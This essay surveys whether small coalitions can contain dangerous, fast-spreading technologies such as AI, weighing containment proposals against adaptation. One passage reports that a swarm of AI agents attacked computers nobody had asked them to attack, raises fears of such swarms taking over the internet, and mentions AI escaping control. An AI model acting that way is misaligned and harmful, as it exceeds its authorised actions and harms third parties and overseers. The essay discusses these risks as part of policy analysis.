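# Can coalitions of governments and firms govern powerful technologies that spread fast?

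## Powerful technologies, how they spread and who might hold them back

Some technologies make people richer and healthier but also give them new ways to harm one another. Governments have long tried to decide who may have these technologies by licensing exports, guarding secrets and inspecting factories. Since the Second World War, they have often done so in small groups. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem. A few companies in a few countries develop it, and it then reaches users almost everywhere. Can a small group of capable governments and firms govern a technology that is useful, dangerous and quick to spread?

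How easily a technology can be controlled depends largely on what it needs. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can produce, so inspectors know what kind of plant to look for. An AI model that its developer has released for download needs only a computer to run it (a powerful one, for the largest models), and anyone who downloads it can pass on a perfect copy. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) draws the same contrast between nuclear technology, whose inputs are handled by specialists, and AI, which is in the hands of ordinary people and spreads on ordinary devices.

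Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the ability to make it, to new users and producers. A technology is dual-use when the same equipment or knowledge serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. The method was one a drug company would use anyway, and within hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software rated as far more toxic. Those ratings were predictions, not laboratory results.

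Containment means limiting who can obtain or build a technology, how fast it spreads, or which uses are possible. Nonproliferation is the narrower aim of keeping a capability, such as nuclear weapons, from new holders without taking it from existing ones. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread, for example by patching software or preparing for epidemics. Containment is easiest where there is a bottleneck, meaning a scarce input, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips, that few suppliers control and users cannot easily replace.

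### What spreads: products, factories and knowledge

Three things can spread, and some are much harder than others for a government to get back once it has let them go.

A supplier can withdraw a finished product more easily than the means of producing it, and knowledge is the hardest to withdraw. A state that has sold fighter aircraft can soon ground them by withholding spare parts. If the buyer has an aircraft factory, however, it can replace the aircraft it loses, so the seller has to disable the factory or cut off its materials. A buyer who expects this will look for other suppliers. Knowledge cannot be returned, and because those who share it also keep it, each transfer increases the number of people who have it. Inspectors who can count a country's centrifuges still cannot confirm that its engineers have forgotten how to build them.

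Software does not fit this order. A downloaded AI model is a finished product, but people can copy it as easily as an idea and retrain it to make new products. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs to AI into algorithms, data and computing hardware, and point out that people can easily copy, share and steal the first two. Only the hardware, like a factory, is hard to copy.

However, an organization can own a technology without being able to use it competently. A navy, for example, may have a ship and its manuals but be unable to use the ship in battle. This is one reason technologies spread at such different speeds.

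### What governs the speed of spread

The best long-run measurements of how technologies spread come from economics. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Adoption here means that the technology had arrived in a country, however few people used it.

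Records seldom give the year a technology arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn (2008) inferred it, using a method described in the working version of their paper. The growth of a new technology is steep at first and then flattens, so if one country's curve is flattening faster than another's at the same date, after allowing for income, the first country must have started more recently. For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Of 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, 394 gave adoption dates more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn discarded those along with the imprecise estimates, which left 836.

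Across those 836, adoption sped up steadily. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, whereas personal computers and the internet took under 15 years. Countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later that it appeared. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the digital revolution did not start the trend. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. This suggests that, for anyone hoping to control a technology, the nature of the technology matters more than which country wants it.

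*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, adds newer goods. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years, with a range from 119 years for ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. Some newer technologies still spread slowly. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37. Part of the gap also comes from the choice of start date. The dataset dates solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954 and electric cars from a prototype of 1973, but it dates 4G from its commercial launch, when most of the slow years had already passed.

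How soon a technology arrives in a country is also different from how widely it is used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology but falling further behind in how widely they use it. Fink and colleagues put the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. However, they found developing economies ahead in 4G, which they measured by the number of people a network covers. Economists care about intensity of use because income depends on it. For a dangerous capability, arrival may be enough to cause harm, since a single capable user can do the damage.

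These datasets consist largely of civilian goods that manufacturers wanted to sell. They give a rough idea of how fast technologies spread when few people are trying to stop them, but little evidence about technologies that their owners guard.

The standard account of how military innovations spread is Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state or group needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. Innovations that require more money or more organisational change spread more slowly and to fewer adopters.

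Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a great deal of the organisation that runs them. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but, because it was the world's best at battleships, used it to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries never tried, and according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, they preferred to buy submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but they need little organisational change, and even a crude one confers enormous power. Horowitz expects more states to be able to afford them as information spreads and the number of experienced scientists grows. Suicide bombing is cheap but organisationally hard. Al-Qaeda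 adopted it, but older, successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he gives more weight to whether anyone outside the armed forces wants the technology. Stealth has only military uses and has spread slowly. Railways moved armies, but merchants paid for most of the track, and no country kept an advantage in them for long. Businesses want AI too. Training an AI system takes a lot of computing hardware, while running it takes far less. If most countries remain unable to get the hardware, Horowitz expects AI to spread mainly through trade, agreements between states and espionage. If computing gets cheaper, he expects many countries to follow the leaders quickly.

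Horowitz based his theory on specific military innovations, each built for a single task. *Engines of power* objects that much work on military innovation treats AI as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, when it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which pervades the economy and keeps improving. Horowitz partly concedes this, comparing AI to the combustion engine and saying that his theory needs adapting. Its two requirements, money and the ability to reorganise, still help to show where controls can work. Outsiders can make a technology more expensive for a country by withholding inputs. They have much less influence over whether its army or firms can reorganise, and where that is the main obstacle, a control may get credit for a delay that would have happened anyway.

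### What a coalition is, and the tools it has

In this debate, a coalition is a small group of the governments and firms that build or supply a technology, acting together to set its rules. Some critics and supporters call it a "coalition of elites".

A coalition's most familiar tool is the export rule, which forbids or restricts the sale of a listed good abroad. States that agree to apply the same export rules to a sensitive good form a supplier group, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. A licence allows a sale or an activity under certain conditions and gives the authorities a record of who has what. Firms often control the limits on access. An AI developer that keeps a model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet can cut off a customer who misuses it, but it cannot do so once the customer has a copy. Shared standards, such as a common safety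 test before release, stop members from undercutting one another.

The other two tools are inspection, which shows whether others are complying, and sanctions, which penalize cheating. Inspection works poorly for some technologies. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that inspectors can count the explosives in a magazine without making them less effective, but cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, so a state that shows them to inspectors compromises them.

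A universal treaty, open to every state, has a better claim to speak for everyone, but it is slow. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that binding conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It sees a role for narrow coalitions whose members share aims, have the relevant capabilities and can move faster, and for other bodies in which companies are formal members alongside governments. However, countries outside these groups may build rival institutions, which the paper considers especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China.

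A state acting alone needs nobody's agreement, but it can control only what it supplies or can reach by pressure. If a foreign firm makes an adequate substitute, the state's controls may mainly shift business to that firm. Firms that regulate themselves are closest to the technology and can change their practices quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues think self-regulation is useful but insufficient for AI, because the rewards for taking risks are likely to outweigh the disapproval of peers. They have a similar worry about national rules when countries compete by loosening them.

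They also find only one multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies, which is nonproliferation combined with norms about use. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when they had no ready substitute for it. This record suggests that a coalition is much more likely to succeed in keeping a technology from others than in giving it up itself. They also discuss an international monopoly, in which one body would control the most advanced technology. This would need less intrusive monitoring, possibly at the expense of national sovereignty.

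### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether a control worked often have different results in mind. The strictest is prevention, where nobody outside the group ever acquires the capability. The diffusion data cannot show how often this happens, because they include only technologies that spread.

A second result is that outsiders get the capability later than they otherwise would have. The value of this delay depends heavily on how fast the technology would have spread anyway. Two extra years would barely change the 119-year lag for ships but would double the lag for 4G. The value also depends on whether anybody uses the time, which is why some writers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

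A coalition may also aim to limit a capability to a handful of states when dozens could have built it. But a small number of holders doesn't show that a coalition's controls worked. Few navies operate aircraft carriers, and no supplier group arranged that. Nuclear weapons are a mixed case, because cost held some states back while others that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States instead, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's account of Horowitz's book. Judging a control's effect therefore requires an estimate of how many states would have had the capability without it.

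The broadest test of a coalition is whether it reduces harm, meaning fewer attacks, accidents and deaths, however many people hold the technology. A coalition that only briefly delayed the technology's spread could still pass if its members used the delay to repair what was vulnerable. A coalition could also keep the number of holders low and still do badly by withholding a useful technology from people who needed it.

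### Three positions

Supporters of containment believe that a small coalition can limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and should do so while it has the chance. Suleyman (2025), in an excerpt from *The Coming Wave*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down technologies at any stage. Supporters of adaptation expect such capabilities to spread whatever a coalition does, and would put the effort into defences. A third camp objects to a closed group making the decision. One of its complaints, which Hatz (2025) records in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is that a "club" of technologically advanced states risks deepening the world's division into haves and have-nots.

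People disagree about whether a powerful technology has a bottleneck that a coalition can control, how well past coalitions worked, whether the necessary members will join and stay, and what delaying the technology's spread would achieve.

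## The case for containment by a small coalition

People want a small coalition for different reasons. Some hope to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, some to keep democracies ahead of China, and since the autumn of 2026 several heads of AI companies have wanted help in slowing their own work. They share most of one argument:

1. Some capabilities would let a few people do vast harm. Noah Smith, the economist who introduces Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, fears viruses designed with AI. He notes that the world already has doomsday cults and individuals who might release one.
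2. Defence may lag behind attack. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, observe that the United States remains poorly prepared for biological dangers even after Covid-19.
3. Few actors hold the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models and the means of making them. Only a handful of companies appear able to do the most advanced work. Outside China, the hardware comes mainly from the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel.
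4. A few actors can agree sooner than many.
5. Those few should therefore act while they still hold the frontier. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects that without intervention today's frontier risks will eventually come from open-source models on consumer hardware.

Small groups seem to agree sooner than large ones mainly when their members are already on friendly terms. Zelikow and colleagues call the record of universal controls bad, and count the conventions on biological and chemical weapons among the discouraging cases. But they also recall that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

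Eighteen years would be far too long for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

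### If anyone could build a bomb

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of the fear that a few people could do vast harm. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put back a ball it has drawn, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided a black one largely by luck.

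Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need materials that individuals couldn't get. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that anyone could have released the same energy by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In that case, no government could have taken glass, metal and batteries away from everyone.

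Supporters of containment care how many people can build the bomb, even if almost all of them are harmless, because the risk of an attack grows with their number. Suppose, for illustration, that each person able to build it has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.1% if a thousand people can build it and about 63% if a million can.

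Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

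Bostrom's most seriously considered remedy for easily made bombs is policing thorough enough to stop attackers before they act. He sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the feeds, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. If a tag cost about $140 per person per year, the whole system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom recognises that a tyrant could abuse such a system. He describes it to show what safety might require in that situation and doesn't recommend that anyone build it now.

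The thought experiment shows that surviving earlier inventions is weak evidence that we will survive the next one, but it cannot show that AI or biotechnology is a black ball. It is also an awkward argument for a small coalition. If the ingredients were glass and batteries, a supplier group would have nothing to withhold, and a single country that refused to police its citizens would leave everyone exposed. A coalition can help only while a dangerous capability depends on something scarce. Its best use may be to keep the world from reaching the point where only mass surveillance could contain such a capability.

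### Why try to contain what usually spreads

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar start from a similar fear in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a speaker described the falling price of DNA synthesisers, machines that print genetic material, and concluded that one person could probably already kill a billion people.

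In Suleyman and Bhaskar's account, useful technologies tend to spread because they get cheaper, demand grows, and more people learn to make them. Rulers who resisted usually only delayed the spread. Elizabeth I turned down a knitting machine for fear of unemployment, and the Ottomans long restricted printing, but both technologies arrived anyway. Suleyman and Bhaskar treat nuclear weapons as a partial exception, which they attribute to high cost, complexity, decades of diplomacy and some luck. They expect AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain because both improve quickly, have many uses and give small groups disproportionate power, and AI can increasingly act by itself. Rivalry between states, profit, open scientific publishing and researchers' ambition also drive both technologies forward.

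Like the diffusion data, this history mostly covers things that people wanted to sell, so it is weaker evidence about capabilities that nearly every government fears.

Suleyman and Bhaskar nevertheless say that containment must be possible, because they find the alternatives intolerable. If dangerous tools spread unchecked, they expect a catastrophe sooner or later. If states try to prevent one by watching everybody, as in Bostrom's panopticon, the result is a dystopia. Giving up on new technology would bring stagnation, which they also consider disastrous for societies with ageing populations and a warming climate. They propose ten steps for following a narrow path between these outcomes.

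The steps begin with the technology and work outwards. Governments and firms would pay for safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, and auditors would inspect what developers build. States would use choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to gain time. Critics would help build the technology in order to shape it, companies would adopt structures that give weight to goals besides profit, and governments would acquire their own technical expertise and license the most advanced work. States would also sign treaties with each other, developers would build a culture of admitting failures openly, and popular movements would press for all these measures. The tenth step is to keep the other nine working together indefinitely.

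The preceding chapters make this programme hard to believe in. In their account, rivalry, profit and ambition make spread almost unstoppable, yet most of the programme's steps require the same states and companies to act against those incentives. Suleyman conceded part of this in *The AI power paradox* (2023), where he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that few powerful constituencies favoured containing AI. The need for containment doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. The choke points are the most concrete of the steps, because the few who control a scarce input can act without waiting for everyone else, but even these only delay the spread.

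### Who would join, and what each would do

Bremmer and Suleyman give companies the largest formal role. They reason that a handful of firms decide what AI models can do and who may use them, so an agreement that leaves those firms out will fail. Companies would attend international summits and sign agreements alongside states, though without the same rights, and states would keep a final veto. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when he co-wrote the essay, and he and Bremmer acknowledge that firms might bend the rules to their own advantage.

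They call the approach "technoprudential", after the macroprudential rules that protect the financial system as a whole, and divide the work among three institutions. A scientific panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would establish the facts and advise governments. A second institution would manage the rivalry between the United States and China. Under it, a third party would propose and police limits, and chips and data centres would be monitored. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body through which finance ministries and central banks watch for financial crises, would respond to emergencies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

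This plan begins with a coalition, but Bremmer and Suleyman want all the major AI powers to take part eventually. They want rules that are "watertight everywhere", since one dangerous model released from a badly governed country could do untold damage. Yet they also say that governments can do little to stop a model from spreading once a developer has trained it, which suggests that nobody can meet this standard.

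Zelikow and colleagues propose a more limited arrangement, a small inner circle that would start with the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It would expand by deliberate choice. They advise against simply adopting the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Members would study what the worst people in the world might do with the most advanced AI, and prepare countermeasures. This could include building models designed to do terrible harm, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens. The circle would inform regulators but would not regulate.

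The proposal would add a looser suppliers' group for computing hardware around the small coalition, and China would be welcome to join that group if it set up its own safety institute. Similarly, countries that plan their nuclear defence together also belong to a wider group of nuclear suppliers. A still wider scientific panel would share what its members learn about AI's risks.

Private companies would do most of the inner circle's technical work, because Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching the firms' money, staff and know-how. Governments would contribute classified intelligence about threats, long-term contracts, protection for data centres, and faster access to land and electricity. American law already allows the president to claim scarce chips for defence and compel firms to take part, but Zelikow and colleagues would rather not rely on nationalisation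 or "blunt coercion". Firms that received special support would accept public duties in return, and possibly limits on buying suppliers or competitors.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on physical control in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt, a former head of Google, is also one of Zelikow's co-authors. Their strategy combines deterrence between great powers, economic competitiveness and nonproliferation, which is meant to keep AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like fissile material, licensing exports, recording where the chips are and checking on buyers. Manufacturers could add features that reveal a chip's location. AI developers would protect their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, from spies and disloyal employees.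 They would also build in safeguards against malicious requests and check the identity of customers who want dangerous capabilities.

This design needs less goodwill between rivals than the others do. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while aiming thousands of them at each other. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China share a similar interest in keeping catastrophic weapons from terrorists. Because that interest extends only to third parties, it gives neither government a reason to limit what its own laboratories build.

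Countries outside the group would have to accept its rules or find a way around them, and most of these plans offer them little in return for complying. One exception is an idea that Zelikow and colleagues describe without endorsing. It is modeled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that gave up military uses. The leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that agreed to regulate AI at home, and countries that broke the agreement would face export controls on hardware. Zelikow and colleagues think the idea is premature because the leading AI countries have not yet decided how to deal with their own companies.

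Their proposal also differs from the others in how useful it would be if containment failed. They favour a presumption against releasing frontier model weights for download before an independent test, but expect such measures to "mitigate proliferation, not prevent it". If dangerous capabilities spread anyway, they say, governments would have even more need of a partnership that studies threats and prepares countermeasures. A chip register would then be much less useful.

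### Slowing the leaders themselves

These plans mostly guard against outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the leading companies had also become part of the danger and must slow down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that act on their own, had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

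Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults researchers need to understand. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

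His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need an antitrust waiver, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

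Amodei says American companies should not slow down if Chinese ones remain free to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants stricter controls on chips, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He hopes a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate later. Talks would start with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and safety tests before release, and might go on to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

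The plan asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time, a tension it does not resolve, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The article cites a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a pause by the leader can tempt the laggard to sprint. In that model, the temptation ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. The article also doubts that the speed limit could be verified. Amodei takes the American-Soviet missile treaties as his precedent, but satellites could count missiles. A data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions.

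Evidence on the size of the lead is more favorable to Amodei's position. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Followers learn from American outputs, published methods, leaks and proven shortcuts, so they have less to copy when the leaders slow down. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' inputs would erase much of the lead but probably not all of it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also expects US limits to slow China, and suggests that the United States could start with domestic limits and bring in other countries later.

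These estimates are for a policy nobody has tried. Even if the United States stopped all copying, which no control is likely to do, its lead would be a little over a year. This is near the low end of the time Amodei hopes to gain, although the lead would last longer if a slowdown also held back the followers.

Another objection is to the goal itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain how a modest advantage in AI models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

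In November Amodei turned from voluntary steps to law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he does not think voluntary restraint is enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he reasons that a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines.

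He proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before they release it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
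3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, much as some banks house their supervisors.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a regulator could extend. Safety work could continue during the wait.
5. Regulators can stop the training or use of a model that passes a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he leaves the levels for an expert agency to set.

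The waiting period is the most unusual of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Anthropic*, 2026). The wait would give people time to examine each new model before it contributed to its successor. Anthropic itself is trying a wait of only 14 days (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). A company that waits much longer than its rivals may lose ground to them.

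Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports much of this but doubts that it would have much effect. He notes that the major laboratories already test their models, and that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it could not. Amodei's promise to stop in that case depends on Anthropic being able to discover this.

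Fist and Khan offer a more cautious version of the case. They are unsure how close companies are to automating AI research, and they recognise that slowing AI would delay benefits such as new medicines. They therefore want the American government to start developing the means to slow AI, through measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies had signed a similar open letter, which called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. A government that builds such tools still has to be willing to use them, and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

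### What the case needs to be true

Containment is worthwhile only if the harm a capability does depends on how many people hold it. This is most plausible where one user can do great damage and a defence takes years to build. If defenders can repair the weakness it exploits in weeks, or if the few original holders are the most likely to misuse it, keeping it from everyone else achieves much less.

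The coalition also has to keep control of a bottleneck. Controlling chips would not be enough once outsiders had a model's weights, so the coalition would have to protect the weights too, and its members would have to agree not to publish dangerous models. Zelikow and colleagues warn that the assumption that only a few companies can produce dangerous AI may be wrong.

The coalition's members have to agree faster than outsiders can catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that catching up takes Chinese laboratories 6 to 7 months. The members also have to use the time they gain for safety research and defences.

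Amodei's version also requires the leaders to restrain themselves. The historical record that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe gives little reason to expect this. Amodei is asking it of the United States and its companies, while also saying that they must not let a rival build the technology first.

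## The case for adapting to spread instead of preventing it

Supporters of adaptation share many of the fears that motivate containment, but they expect each dangerous capability to get cheaper every year after it first appears. Keeping it from everyone would therefore mean controlling more and more people ever more closely.

### Why a capability gets cheaper

Training an AI model to a given standard costs less each year because chips and methods improve, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 160-fold in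 four years. The actual cost fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as *p = f(i)*, where *i* is the money spent on computing for training and *f* improves over time. As *f* improves, the same performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The same money also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Their lead shrinks only where there is little left to improve, as with software that reads handwritten digits. Defenders with the best models can therefore hope to stay ahead of attackers, but only in tasks where a better model still helps.

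Using a finished model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Even at the slower rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost $16 in four years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Test scores are a rough guide to what a model could do for an attacker, but an attacker's costs would presumably fall for the same reasons.

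### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She is open to the controls they propose, but rejects the goal of keeping AI capable of causing catastrophes from terrorists indefinitely.

A government can aim its rules at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, or at a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier costs more each year, so only a few companies do it and a government can keep track of them. But any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach, and the risk of terrorism depends on whether a model has reached a fixed level. A model that could help a novice engineer smallpox would be just as dangerous years later, when it was no longer the best in the world and ran on a laptop.

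Toner asks the reader to imagine that building a nuclear bomb had taken less and less uranium over time. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. With AI, she says, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She describes how a government committed to permanent nonproliferation could gradually arrive at the surveillance in Bostrom's thought experiment, which began in a world where anyone could make a bomb.

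A government could also give up enforcing its rules before it reached that point. Her argument is about what permanent nonproliferation would require, and it does not imply that every control on AI ends in a police state.

Opponents of AI controls often stop here, but Toner thinks the original danger remains. She proposes treating the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier ones as an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could train the operators of essential services, put the best AI models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop universal flu vaccines and antivirals that work on many viruses, stockpile protective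 equipment, and improve disease monitoring. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch of the scale of effort required.

Defenders can lengthen the buffer by starting earlier if they see a capability coming, for example because companies test how much their models help people make biological weapons. Developers can also lengthen it by holding the capability back for a while. Toner supports limited nonproliferation for this purpose, and values the lag of months or years that already exists before an open equivalent of a new model appears.

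She doesn't promise that this will be enough. The buffer might be too short, several threats might arrive together, or someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, since nobody has experience adapting to machines more capable than people. She finds export controls on chips more realistic when the aim is to limit how many developers can reach the frontier.

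### Breaking the chain between capability and harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for finding ways to adapt. It divides the path to harm into five steps: development of a capability, diffusion to users, potentially harmful use, initial harm, and wider impact. Containment acts on the first two steps and adaptation on the rest. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

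Suppose a gang uses AI to write to a company's accounts department in the style of a real supplier, asking it to pay the next invoice into a new bank account.

| Link | What happens in the fraud | What could interrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A developer trains a model that writes convincing business emails | The developer trains the model to refuse requests that look fraudulent |
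| Diffusion | The gang gets access to the model | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and closes the accounts of abusers |
| Use | The gang sends thousands of emails with details of real transactions | Avoidance: companies stop publishing staff and supplier details, and police make punishment more likely |
| Initial harm | An employee believes the email and pays the gang | Defence: filters flag the sender, and staff must phone the supplier before they change its bank details |
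| Impact | The company cannot pay its workers | Remedy: the bank recalls the payment, or an insurer covers the loss |

Bernardi and colleagues use a similar example, in which a criminal sends targeted emails to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. One of their remedies is to keep false documents on the manufacturer's servers, which would mislead whoever bought the stolen files.

If the gang downloads an open-weight model and strips out its safeguards, the first two rows of the table offer little protection, but the phone call to the supplier works as well as before. Several imperfect defences can together greatly reduce losses. In an invented example, if avoidance halves the number of emails, defence stops 90% of the rest, and banks recover half the money, losses fall to 2.5% of what they would have been. But cheap AI also lets the gang send more emails. If it sends 40 times as many and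 the defences work no better, losses return to their original level.

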